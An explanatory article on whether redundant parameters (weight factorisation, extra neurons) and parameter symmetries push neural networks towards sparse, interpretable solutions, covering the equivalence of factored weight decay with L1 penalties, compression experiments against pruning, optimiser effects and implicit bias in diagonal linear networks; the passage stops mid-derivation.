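# Whether overparameterisation or symmetry makes neural networks sparse and interpretable

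## What redundancy, symmetry, sparsity and interpretability mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function fit a set of examples. Most networks in practical use have many more parameters than they need to compute the function they learn. They also have symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that do not affect the output. Some researchers hold that the surplus parameters or the symmetries steer training towards sparse solutions, in which most parts of the network are zero, and that people can understand the parts that remain. The claim matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's internals how it produces its output, because the neurons of an ordinary network often match nothing a person would recognise.

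### How a network computes and learns

A neuron multiplies each input by a number called the weight of that connection, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. It applies a fixed nonlinear function to this sum, and the output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and one layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate these layers with attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Both add their results to a shared running total called the residual stream.

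The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples, computes which direction of change in the parameters would lower the loss fastest, moves the parameters a little that way, and repeats with a new batch. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Each batch gives a slightly different direction, so the path is noisy, and some arguments in later sections depend on that noise.

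Practitioners often add a penalty to the loss. With weight decay, or the L2 penalty, training minimises $\ell_0(\theta, x) + \gamma\|\theta\|^2$ for an example $x$ and parameters $\theta$, where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute values instead. The choice of penalty determines whether weights reach exactly zero. Suppose the data alone would put a single weight at 1, with loss $(w-1)^2$. Adding $\lambda w^2$ moves the minimum to $1/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero. Adding $\lambda|w|$ moves it to $1-\lambda/2$ for $\lambda$ below 2, and to exactly zero for larger $\lambda$. This is the reason for the textbook view that weight decay gives dense solutions, which *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) disputes for deep networks.

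The drawback of the L1 penalty is that it has no derivative at zero. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) explains that SGD tends to oscillate around such a point, so it produces much less sparsity than the penalty should in theory. A more direct method is pruning, which means training the network, setting weights to zero by a rule (often the smallest ones first), and checking how much accuracy remains. The compression ratio is the original number of weights divided by the number still non-zero, so a network that keeps 5% of its weights has a weight sparsity of 95% and a compression ratio of 20.

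### Two kinds of redundancy

Overparameterisation, giving a model more adjustable numbers than its function requires, covers two rather different operations.

One is weight factorisation, in which Kolb and colleagues replace the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ by a product $\boldsymbol\omega_1 \odot \cdots \odot \boldsymbol\omega_D$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry and $D$ is the number of factors. With $D = 3$, a network of a million weights trains with three million parameters. Multiplying the factors together after training gives a million weights again. The larger model can compute only what the original could. Kolb and colleagues stress that factorisation changes the dynamics of training but not this expressive capacity.

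The other operation is to add neurons to a layer. This enlarges the set of functions that the network can compute, and the extra neurons do not fold away at the end. They might have zero weights, duplicate one another, or each compute part of the function. A neuron with outgoing weight 4 can be replaced by two copies with outgoing weights 1 and 3, or 2 and 2, without changing the output, so these solutions fit the data equally well. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, start from the fact that an overparameterised network can fit the same dataset in many ways, which raises the questions of which solution to prefer and which penalty will produce it. Sometimes training favours certain solutions even without a penalty, which is called implicit bias.

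A result about factors therefore does not automatically apply to neurons, even though the two share a name. The strongest theorems are about factors, while much of the everyday interest in "big models" is about neurons.

### Two kinds of symmetry

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a parameter symmetry, in its strictest form, as a transformation $g$ of the parameters with $f(g\cdot\theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$ for every $\theta$ and every input $x$. The simplest case is a permutation. If two neurons in a layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Rescaling is another symmetry. With ReLU, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by a positive number $c$ and dividing all the weights out of it by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. Attention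 heads have a larger family of symmetries, in which any invertible matrix can act on the query weights if its inverse acts on the key weights.

Equivariance is a symmetry involving transformations of the data. A layer is equivariant to shifts if moving an image three pixels to the left moves the layer's output three pixels to the left. Convolutional networks get this property by using the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The designer chooses this symmetry because the task has it, whereas parameter symmetries are mostly side effects of the architecture. Equivariance also tends to reduce the number of parameters, because positions share weights, while parameter symmetries tend to accompany a larger number. Anyone who argues that symmetry makes networks interpretable therefore needs to specify which kind they mean.

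### When redundancy and symmetry are the same thing

The smallest factorised model is $y = u \cdot v \cdot x$. The pairs $(u, v) = (2, 3)$ and $(6, 1)$ both give $y = 6x$. One number, 6, determines this function, but the model has two parameters, so one is redundant. The model also has a rescaling symmetry, because multiplying $u$ by any non-zero $c$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ leaves the product unchanged. With $c = 3$, this takes $(2, 3)$ to $(6, 1)$. The one redundant parameter corresponds to the one direction in which this symmetry can move the model, along the hyperbola $uv = 6$, without changing the function.

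Kolb and colleagues call this an artificial symmetry because the factorisation creates it in any model with any loss. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons, by contrast, arises naturally from the activation function.

The points $(2, 3)$ and $(6, 1)$ fit the data equally well, but weight decay penalises $(6, 1)$ more because its sum of squares is 37 rather than 13. The lowest sum of squares on the hyperbola is 12, at $u = v = \sqrt{6}$. Because weight decay penalises equivalent parameters differently, applying it to the factors can act as an L1 penalty on their product, as the next section shows. The model also has a mirror symmetry, since swapping $u$ and $v$ reflects the point through the line $u = v$. Ziyin's theorem about such reflections is discussed later.

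The overlap extends beyond this toy example. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) shows that overparameterisation adds symmetries among the weights, though the paper is concerned with easier optimisation, not sparsity. Zhao and colleagues attribute "a significant portion" of the redundancy in modern networks to parameter symmetries.

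Parameters can also be idle, or "degenerate", for reasons that depend on the data. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) lists several. For example, the activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, or several ReLU neurons may switch on for exactly the same examples. A different dataset could remove that redundancy without any change to the architecture. Symmetry can also exist without surplus neurons, since the neurons in a layer can be permuted even when all of them are needed.

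### What can be sparse

"Sparse" can describe a network's weights or its activations. Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero, which is fixed once the network is trained. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are inactive on a given input, so it varies from input to input. A network can easily have one without the other. For example, a neuron with only two non-zero incoming weights out of a thousand may still be active on every input, while one with a thousand non-zero weights may almost never be active.

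Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, distinguish weight sparsity from activation sparsity. In the sparsest language models they trained, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, compared with 1 activation in 4. They also warn against confusing weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, which runs only a few of its sub-networks on each input. Nearly all the weights of such a model are non-zero, so they call it dense.

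Connections can also be sparse relative to one task, if the task uses few of them. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a specific behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quote mark. Gao and colleagues define its nodes as individual neurons, attention channels, and the points at which a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges. Zeros in the weights limit how many edges a circuit can have, but a circuit can still be large, because a task might need most of the remaining connections.

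### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones, such as a programming keyword and the names of rivers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that changing a polysemantic neuron's activation must also change what the network does about each of the concepts.

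The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature is whatever in the activations corresponds to a concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one neuron and two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The neuron's value is the first feature minus the second. One ReLU recovers the first feature from positive values, and another recovers the second from negative values. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each feature independently appears on 1% of inputs, both appear on one input in 10,000. Overlap therefore causes few errors when features are rare, so training can favour it.

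Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored on two neurons, one each, and rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and rotating back recovers the original features, so there is no superposition. Whether training favours the unrotated arrangement depends on the network's architecture. A layer has a privileged basis if something makes certain directions special. ReLU makes the directions of individual neurons special because it acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the computation. The residual stream has no such operation, and features there may lie in any direction. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there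 were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

### How researchers measure interpretability

There is no agreed unit of interpretability, and the rival measures do not always move together.

Gao and colleagues use circuit size as their main measure of interpretability. They wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code and, for each task, pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still reached a set loss, holding every deleted node at its average activation. The score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks, and lower is better. They call this measure "only a proxy", which seems right because a circuit of nine edges could still be baffling. So for three tasks they also worked through the circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit.

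Other work measures how selective neurons are, by counting how many respond to one property of the input or by scoring how cleanly different units separate different properties. These two measures can disagree. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered objects, *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) reports similar separation scores for two sparsification methods, 0.18 and 0.17, but counts 328 specialised neurons under one and 86 under the other.

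A third approach is to have a person or a language model describe what a neuron or feature stands for, then grade the description by how well it predicts when that neuron or feature will be active. Barez and colleagues propose a more demanding test, which measures how much an explanation increases the rate at which people correctly predict the model's behaviour. Description scores alone can mislead because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network may not use a feature that someone can describe well. They also report results for sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Versions whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

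### The two links in the claim

The claim that redundancy or symmetry makes networks interpretable combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that redundancy or symmetry makes networks sparse, which researchers can test with proofs and by counting zeros. The second is that sparsity makes networks interpretable. Counting zeros isn't enough to test this, because researchers also have to find out what the remaining parts do.

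Ziyin, and Kolb and colleagues, are the main supporters of the first link. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory*, proposing parameter symmetry as a unifying principle for deep learning theory. Gao and colleagues support the second link, as does *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which takes the single weight as its unit of analysis. Gao and colleagues make their models sparse by forcing weights to zero, so their work does not support the first link. By contrast, *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* reports that interpretability collapses under strong sparsification, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that redundant parameters hide a network's structure.

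## The case that redundant factors make weights sparse

The case that redundancy makes weights sparse is strongest for weight factorisation, where a short proof shows that extra factors combined with weight decay lead to zero weights. The smooth training objective then has the same solutions as one with an L1 penalty. Whether real training reaches those solutions has to be tested by experiment, and depends a good deal on the learning rate, the starting values and the optimiser.

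### From weight decay to an L1 penalty

Take a single weight $w$ and replace it by the product $uv$. Training now minimises the loss plus the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)$. Pairs with the same product have the same loss, so only the penalty separates them. Since $(|u|-|v|)^2$ is never negative, expanding it gives

$$u^2+v^2 \;\ge\; 2|u||v| \;=\; 2|w|.$$

Multiplying by $\lambda/2$ shows that the penalty is at least $\lambda|w|$. It equals $\lambda|w|$ only when the factors are balanced, meaning $|u|=|v|=\sqrt{|w|}$. An unbalanced pair cannot be a minimum, because evening out the factors would lower the penalty and leave the loss alone. Therefore

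$$\min_{u,v}\left[\ell(uv)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)\right]=\min_{w}\left[\ell(w)+\lambda|w|\right].$$

The L1 problem on the right-hand side has a kink at zero. The left-hand side doesn't, so ordinary gradient methods can handle it. The argument relies on the rescaling symmetry of the factors, which Ziyin treats as one case of a more general theorem.

Training also moves $u$ and $v$ towards balance. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$, the gradient is $gv+\lambda u$ for $u$ and $gu+\lambda v$ for $v$. In the limit of very small steps, the terms containing $g$ cancel out of the change in $u^2-v^2$, so weight decay shrinks this difference in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$ over training time $t$, whatever the loss is.

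For example, suppose the loss is $\frac12(w-a)^2$, which is smallest at $w=a$. A plain weight with the usual penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ settles at $a/(1+\lambda)$. A factored weight settles at $a-\lambda$ if $a$ is above $\lambda$, and at zero if $a$ is between zero and $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $a=0.3$, the plain weight ends at 0.2 and the factored weight at 0. With the same $\lambda$ and $a=2$, they end at 1.33 and 1.5.

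One factored weight goes to zero and the other does not because the objective changes differently near zero. Setting both factors to a small number $m$ instead of zero changes the objective by about $(\lambda-a)m^2$. With $a=0.3$ the change is $+0.2m^2$, so moving away from zero increases the objective and zero is a minimum. With $a=2$ it is $-1.5m^2$, so even a small move away from zero grows. However, setting the $a=0.3$ weight to zero raises its data loss from 0.005 to 0.045, and the $a=2$ weight ends up half a unit short of its best value.

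### Why SGD with a plain L1 penalty misses the zeros

Adding the L1 penalty directly may be simpler, but it causes the oscillation mentioned earlier, even if the two objectives have the same minima. This happens because the penalty's gradient is $+\lambda$ just above zero and $-\lambda$ just below, however small the weight is. In the example with $a=0.3$ and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight at 0.01 jumps to $-0.011$ and then to 0.070. It keeps moving between about $-0.02$ and 0.08 as long as the learning rate stays at 0.1.

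The decay on a factor is proportional to the factor, so it weakens as the factor shrinks and doesn't overshoot zero. Near zero, each step in the same example multiplies both factors by about 0.98, so their product falls from 0.1 to one ten-millionth in about 330 steps. The product never reaches exactly zero, so Kolb and colleagues set any product below about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ to zero after training. That cutoff is roughly the rounding precision of 32-bit arithmetic, so choosing it takes much less judgement than choosing a pruning threshold.

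They also checked whether a better threshold would fix plain L1. They trained a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, at 100 penalty strengths, pruned every model by weight size, and compared the best results. At 80% accuracy, the plain L1 network needed twice as many weights as the two-factor network and three times as many as the three-factor one. The oscillation had apparently led SGD to networks that are harder to prune.

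### The two-factor method in statistics and deep learning

The idea comes from statistics. Ziyin and Wang (2023), in *spred*, name Grandvalet (1998) as one of the first to suggest that a redundant parameterisation with an L2 penalty resembles an L1 penalty, though his equivalence was only approximate. Hoff (2017) proved the equivalence for linear models, including the harder claim that every local minimum of the factored problem is also a local minimum of the L1 problem. His algorithm alternately fixes one factor and solves for the other by ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty), which is convenient for linear models but does not carry over easily to neural networks. Poon and Peyré (2021) extended the theory to convex losses, which still excludes neural networks.

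Ziyin and Wang, in a paper first titled *Sparsity by Redundancy*, removed the restriction to convex losses. They prove that the factored objective and the L1 objective have matching local minima as well as matching global ones, with $|u|=|v|$ at every stationary point of the factored objective. When both gradients above are zero, multiplying the first by $u$ and the second by $v$ and subtracting gives $\lambda(u^2-v^2)=0$, so $|u|=|v|$. Another of their theorems implies that saddle points, where training can stall, are no harder to escape in the factored problem than in the original.

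So factorisation neither adds nor removes bad minima, and SGD can still end in a poor solution if the L1 problem has one nearby. The theorem also limits how much of the sparsity can be credited to redundancy, because the sparse solutions are those of the L1 penalty on the original, unfactored network. The extra factors make them reachable by gradient descent. Ziyin and Wang say explicitly that their method can do no better than an L1 penalty.

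The first experiment applied the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) to data for which a formula gives the exact answer. The factored model matched that answer at every penalty strength. Gradient descent on the unfactored L1 objective never reached a sparse solution.

Ziyin and Wang next tried to predict medical classes from gene activity, using six public datasets averaging 300 samples, 40,000 gene features and 10 classes. An ordinary network can memorise so few samples. They multiplied each gene's value by its own trainable number before passing it to both a linear model and a small neural network, and applied weight decay to all the parameters. If a gene's multiplier goes to zero, neither model can use that gene.

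The better of Ziyin and Wang's two versions beat HSIC-Lasso, an established feature-selection method, on five of the six datasets by about 1 to 18 percentage points. Its accuracy ranged from 19% to 60%, while a network with a plain L1 penalty scored between 7% and 18%. This is good evidence that factorisation makes the L1 penalty usable in a network. The comparison with ordinary deep learning is a little less clear than they suggest, because a network with only weight decay also beat HSIC-Lasso on one breast-cancer dataset, with 51% accuracy. Predictive accuracy also does not establish that the selected genes are the biologically important ones.

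The last experiments compressed image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights kept more than 90% accuracy at a compression ratio of 500. Ziyin and Wang reported that this was five times the ratio of any method they compared. Weak baselines probably explain some of that gap. In their runs, magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, fell to chance accuracy at a ratio of 10. Kolb and colleagues later used magnitude pruning on the same architecture and dataset and reached a ratio of 211 while losing at most five points of accuracy. In that comparison, two-factor training reached 466, about twice as high.

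### More than two factors

Kolb and colleagues extended the method to any number of factors $D$ and called it Deep Weight Factorization. Their penalty on one weight is $\frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_d \omega_d^2$. The arithmetic mean of the squared factors is at least their geometric mean, so

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\omega_d^2 \;\ge\; |\omega_1\omega_2\cdots\omega_D|^{2/D} \;=\; |w|^{2/D},$$

again with equality when all the factors have the same size. Weight decay on $D$ factors therefore acts as an $L_{2/D}$ penalty on the weight. The exponent is 1 for two factors, 2/3 for three and 1/2 for four. Kolb and colleagues prove that the global and local minima match for every $D$.

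As the exponent shrinks, the penalty comes closer to counting the non-zero weights. The penalty on a weight of 0.001 is $0.001\lambda$ with two factors, $0.01\lambda$ with three and about $0.03\lambda$ with four. For a weight of 8, it is $8\lambda$, $4\lambda$ and about $2.8\lambda$. Extra factors therefore penalise small weights more and large ones less. In the example with $a=2$, three factors give a weight of about 1.72, which is closer to the best fit than the 1.5 from two.

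An L1 penalty can also give no zeros at all. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem where this happens for any number of weights. In the two-weight version, every pair $(w_1,w_2)$ within distance 1 of the point $(1,1)$ is acceptable. The L1 penalty is 0.59 at $(0.29, 0.29)$ and 1 at the sparse pair $(1,0)$, so minimising it selects the pair with no zeros. With four factors, the penalties are 1.08 and 1, so minimising selects the sparse pair. Three factors are not enough, because the penalty at $(0.29, 0.29)$ is then only 0.88, still below the sparse pair's 1.

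The stronger penalty also has an unwanted side effect: weights can get stuck at zero. Suppose all $D$ factors have size $m$. The gradient of the loss with respect to one factor contains the product of the others, so it shrinks like $m^{D-1}$, while the decay shrinks like $m$. With two factors, both shrink at the same rate, and the outcome near zero depends on whether the loss gradient with respect to the product is larger than $\lambda$. With three or more, the decay is always larger once $m$ is small enough, so it pulls the factors back to zero.

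In the example with $a=2$, $\lambda=0.5$ and three factors, the decay is stronger than the gradient of the loss when $m$ is below about 0.17, which corresponds to a weight below about 0.005. A weight that starts there goes to zero, although the best solution is 1.72. This is consistent with the theorem, because zero is a local minimum of the $L_{2/3}$ problem. Some zeros in a deeply factored network may therefore result only from where the weights started. The equivalence proof does not distinguish these from the zeros of weights that the network doesn't need.

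### Getting factored networks to train

Starting values matter because of the trap. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a standard scheme draws weights with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Drawing each of three factors that way gives products around 0.00003, deep inside the trap in the example above. Kolb and colleagues found that standard initialisation consistently failed with more than two factors.

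Drawing the factors from a wider distribution, so that their product has the right variance, only partly fixes the problem. The product of several normally distributed numbers is usually very close to zero, with a few large outliers. Its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is $3^D$ for $D$ factors, or 81 for four factors, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Kolb and colleagues therefore also redraw any factor whose size falls outside a set range. Without this step, even with no penalty, a ten-factor ResNet-18 lost accuracy and contained weights that never changed. Factored biases also need non-zero starting values, because if all the factors of a parameter are zero, each one's gradient is zero and the parameter stays at zero.

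The learning rate matters at least as much. A four-factor network trained at a high learning rate ended with 99.4% of its weights at zero. At a low rate, the same network reached the same test accuracy without becoming sparse. Starting rates just below the point where training becomes unstable gave the best results. Kolb and colleagues conjecture that the noise of large steps drives SGD towards the simpler configurations that the symmetry creates, but concede that researchers understand these dynamics poorly. This is an important qualification to the first link, because the proof shows where the minima are, but two runs on the same objective can still differ greatly in sparsity.

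The high rate also has to come down. On CIFAR-10, a constant high rate made a four-factor ResNet-18 sparse but did not let it generalise, meaning that it did poorly on new images. Lowering the rate gradually gave both sparsity and accuracy, in three phases:

1. The network fits the easy patterns, and the overall size of its weights falls.
2. Accuracy drops for a while and the weights grow again. Kolb and colleagues read this as a reorganisation, and the first zeros appear during it or at its end.
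3. Accuracy recovers and improves while more weights go to zero, at a slowing rate.

A stronger penalty makes the phases follow one another more quickly and the final network sparser, but it delays the improvement on new data relative to the rest of training. Kolb and colleagues compare this delay to grokking, in which a network does well on new data only long after it has fitted its training examples.

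They also measured how far the factors were from balance throughout training. In ResNet-18 and VGG-16, another image classifier, the average imbalance in most layers reached zero almost exactly when sparsity began. The last layer was an exception and became sparse within the first few epochs. The theory predicts the timing seen in the other layers, because the L1-type penalty applies in full only to balanced factors. This match is probably the best evidence that the proposed mechanism operates in real networks.

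### How it compares with pruning

Kolb and colleagues compared their method with magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow on five combinations of network and dataset. SNIP and SynFlow prune before training. SNIP scores each weight by its effect on the loss, and SynFlow scores weights without any data. The table gives the highest compression ratio each method reached while staying within five percentage points of the dense network's accuracy.

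| Network and dataset | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | Magnitude | SNIP | SynFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 141 | 506 | 486 | 156 | 76 | 141 |
| LeNet-5, Kuzushiji-MNIST | 52 | 75 | 75 | 22 | 17 | 21 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 466 | 573 | 445 | 211 | 140 | 210 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 484 | 440 | 215 | 37 | 28 | 46 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 60 | 67 | 13 | 60 | 18 | 24 |

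In every row the best factored network is the sparsest. Kolb and colleagues say it achieves 2 to 5 times the compression of the best pruning method, but that range does not fit all of their results. On CIFAR-100 the lead is more than tenfold. On Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of the five datasets, the lead is slight, with compression of 67 against 60, or 161 against 133 with a tolerance of ten points. Under the stricter tolerance, the four-factor network reaches only 13 on Tiny ImageNet, well behind simple magnitude pruning.

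The advantage also depends on extreme sparsity. With 90% of the weights removed from the LeNet-300-100 network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, magnitude pruning kept 98.3% accuracy and the factored versions about 97.4%. With 99.75% removed, magnitude pruning fell to 75%, while the three-factor version kept 94%. At very high ratios, magnitude pruning and SNIP tend to delete whole layers, which disconnects the network's input from its output. Factorisation spreads the zeros more evenly, leaving more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle.

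Kolb and colleagues tried up to eight factors on the LeNet network. They found no gain in sparsity or accuracy beyond four, and training became steadily less stable as the number of factors grew.

The extra factors add modest computing overhead for networks of this size. They take up memory, but with large batches activations use most of the memory. Ziyin and Wang found that two factors roughly doubled memory use at a batch size of 1, made no observable difference to it at batch sizes above 50, and added about 5% to training time. The memory overhead may be more significant for very large models, where the parameters take up much of the memory.

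### Adaptive optimisers

Kolb and colleagues used SGD for all their benchmark runs. Many other networks are trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. This division has two opposing effects on factored weights.

An optimiser that rescales the gradient can help by weakening the trap at zero. Xu and colleagues analyse a weight written as $x=y^K$, a product of $K$ equal factors. Suppose the best value is 1, $K$ is odd and $y$ starts at $-1$. To reach 1, the weight has to cross zero, but the gradient contains the factor $y^{K-1}$, which vanishes there. They prove that gradient descent with a small enough constant learning rate never crosses zero. If the optimiser divides out the vanishing factor, $y$ converges to 1.

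The other consequence is that the division can change the penalty. In the method that Xu and colleagues propose, called ReWA, a setting $M$ controls how much of the vanishing factor remains, and the optimiser applies weight decay as a separate step that it does not rescale. In the simplest version, training comes to rest where the decay $\lambda y$ cancels $y^M$ times the gradient of the loss. Working back from that condition gives a penalty on $|x|^p$ with

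$$p = 1+\frac{1-M}{K}.$$

Leaving the vanishing factor untouched corresponds to $M=K-1$ and gives the exponent $2/K$ again. Removing it completely corresponds to $M=0$ and gives $1+1/K$, which is above 1. Like ordinary weight decay, a penalty with an exponent above 1 is flat at zero, so it leaves small weights small instead of setting them to zero. With $M=0$, the weight in the earlier example with two factors and $a=0.3$ would settle at about 0.12, whereas SGD would send it to zero. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments use $K=9$ and $M=2$, for an exponent of 8/9. Plain gradient descent with nine factors would give 2/9, a penalty that favours sparsity much more strongly.

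Their main theorem assumes a smooth, bounded loss and bounded parameters. It shows that, after enough steps, each weight is either close to zero or close to a stationary point of the loss plus the modified penalty. Weights can therefore still get stuck at zero by accident. The theorem applies to their own update rule, not to Adam.

Whether the L1 equivalence holds under Adam seems to depend on whether the penalty is part of the loss. If it is, Adam rescales the combined gradient of loss and penalty, which does not move the points where that gradient is zero, so the solutions should stay the same apart from the effects of noise. Ziyin and Wang's lasso experiment, which used Adam as well as gradient descent, supports this. AdamW, the common variant, applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. Xu and colleagues liken it to their rule with $M=0$ and a small stabilising constant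 $\epsilon$. With these settings, their formula multiplies the part of the penalty that produces zeros by $\epsilon$. If the likeness holds, AdamW on factored weights should push towards zero much more weakly than SGD does.

There is little direct evidence. Xu and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ReWA on top of AdamW, and the network kept 90.3% accuracy at a compression ratio of 122 and 82.3% at 158. They report no AdamW run on factored weights without their correction, so the result shows that the combination works but not whether the correction was necessary. The ratio is also well below the 500 that Ziyin and Wang reported at similar accuracy with two factors. In a separate test with SGD, removing weight decay made no clear difference on CIFAR-10 but clearly worsened the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The CIFAR-10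 result fits poorly with the view that weight decay is essential to making weights sparse.

### Whole neurons and larger models

The zeros in these compression experiments are unstructured, which means they can fall anywhere in a weight matrix. A neuron can lose 95% of its incoming weights and still remain in the network. Removing whole units requires a penalty on groups of weights, which factorisation can supply. Ziyin and Wang multiply an entire group $W$ by a single extra number $u$ and apply weight decay to both. By the same inequality as before, the smallest penalty for a given product is proportional to $\|uW\|_2$, the unsquared length of the group's weight vector. This penalty has a kink only where the whole group is zero, so the group's weights become zero together or not at all. Their gene experiment used this method, with one group for each gene.

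*Sparse Gaussian-Mixture-Model Q-Functions via Hadamard Overparametrization for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Vu and Slavakis, 2026) uses factorisation to remove components from a model that estimates the long-run reward of an action. The model starts as a weighted sum of many bell-shaped functions, and training removes the unneeded ones. Vu and Slavakis describe the remaining functions as interpretable because each has an explicit centre and spread. But they chose that form in advance, so the interpretability comes at least as much from the choice of function as from the sparsity. The units that remain in an ordinary network have no such built-in meaning.

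Ziyin and Wang, Kolb and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues ran experiments on regression, gene data and image classification, but not on language models. Xu and colleagues propose their AdamW version for transformers but leave the tests to future work. The results are hard to predict. The equivalence theorem holds for transformers as it does for other networks, but the lead over pruning was smallest on the hardest image dataset, and AdamW's separate weight decay may weaken the penalty that produces the zeros.

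## Whether redundant weights become sparse without a penalty

Redundant factors can produce sparse solutions without weight decay, but in the simple models for which proofs exist, either the factors have to start very close to zero, or the gradients have to be noisy and the learning rate high. Most of the resulting weights are tiny but not exactly zero, and some grow if training continues. More redundancy can also make the solution less sparse, as happens when each weight is built from many products instead of one.

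The penalty caused much of the sparsity in the previous section's solutions. If the factors give sparse solutions without a penalty, that is stronger evidence that redundancy causes sparsity.

### Why small factors grow at different times

Take the product $w=uv$ again, with the loss $\frac12(w-a)^2$ and no penalty, and start $u$ and $v$ at the same small positive value. In the limit of very small steps, each factor changes at the rate $(a-w)$ times the other factor. The two stay equal, so

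$$\frac{dw}{dt}=(a-w)(u^2+v^2)=2w(a-w).$$

For an ordinary weight the rate is $a-w$. The extra $2w$ makes the speed of a factored weight proportional to its current size. Near zero the weight grows exponentially at the rate $2a$, so weights with larger targets quickly pull ahead. Solving the equation gives the time at which a weight that starts at $w_0$ reaches half its target:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(a/w_0-1)}{2a}.$$

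If two redundant weights start at 0.000001, the one with a target of 1 gets halfway there at time 6.9, and the one with a target of 0.1 gets halfway at time 57.6. At time 20, the first has almost reached its target while the second is still at about 0.00005, so stopping then gives a nearly sparse solution. Two ordinary weights that start at zero both get halfway at time 0.69, whatever their targets, so stopping early can't leave one near its target while the other has barely moved.

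By time 80, however, the smaller weight has reached 0.099. When the data determine every weight, this sparsity is temporary, so the trained network is sparse only if training stops at the right time.

A factored weight that starts positive also cannot become negative, because its speed falls to zero as the weight approaches zero. Much of the theory therefore uses weights of the form $u^2-v^2$, where $u$ and $v$ start at the same value $\alpha$, so that each weight starts at zero and can move either way. These models are called diagonal linear networks because each input has its own path to the output. They compute the same functions as ordinary linear regression.

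### How the starting size selects a solution

When there are fewer training examples than inputs, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and training can end at a sparse one even if it isn't stopped early. Suppose the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and a correct output of 2. Any pair of weights with $2w_1+w_2=2$ fits it. The pair $(0.8, 0.4)$ has the smallest sum of squares, and $(1, 0)$ has the smallest sum of absolute values. Ordinary gradient descent from zero ends at $(0.8, 0.4)$. The table shows where a diagonal linear network ends.

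| Starting size $\alpha$ of the factors | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.001 |

From a small start, the first weight grows at twice the exponential rate of the second and fits the example before the second becomes noticeable.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved the general result. If training in very small steps fits the data exactly, it ends at the exact fit that minimises

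$$\sum_i \alpha^2\, q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}.$$

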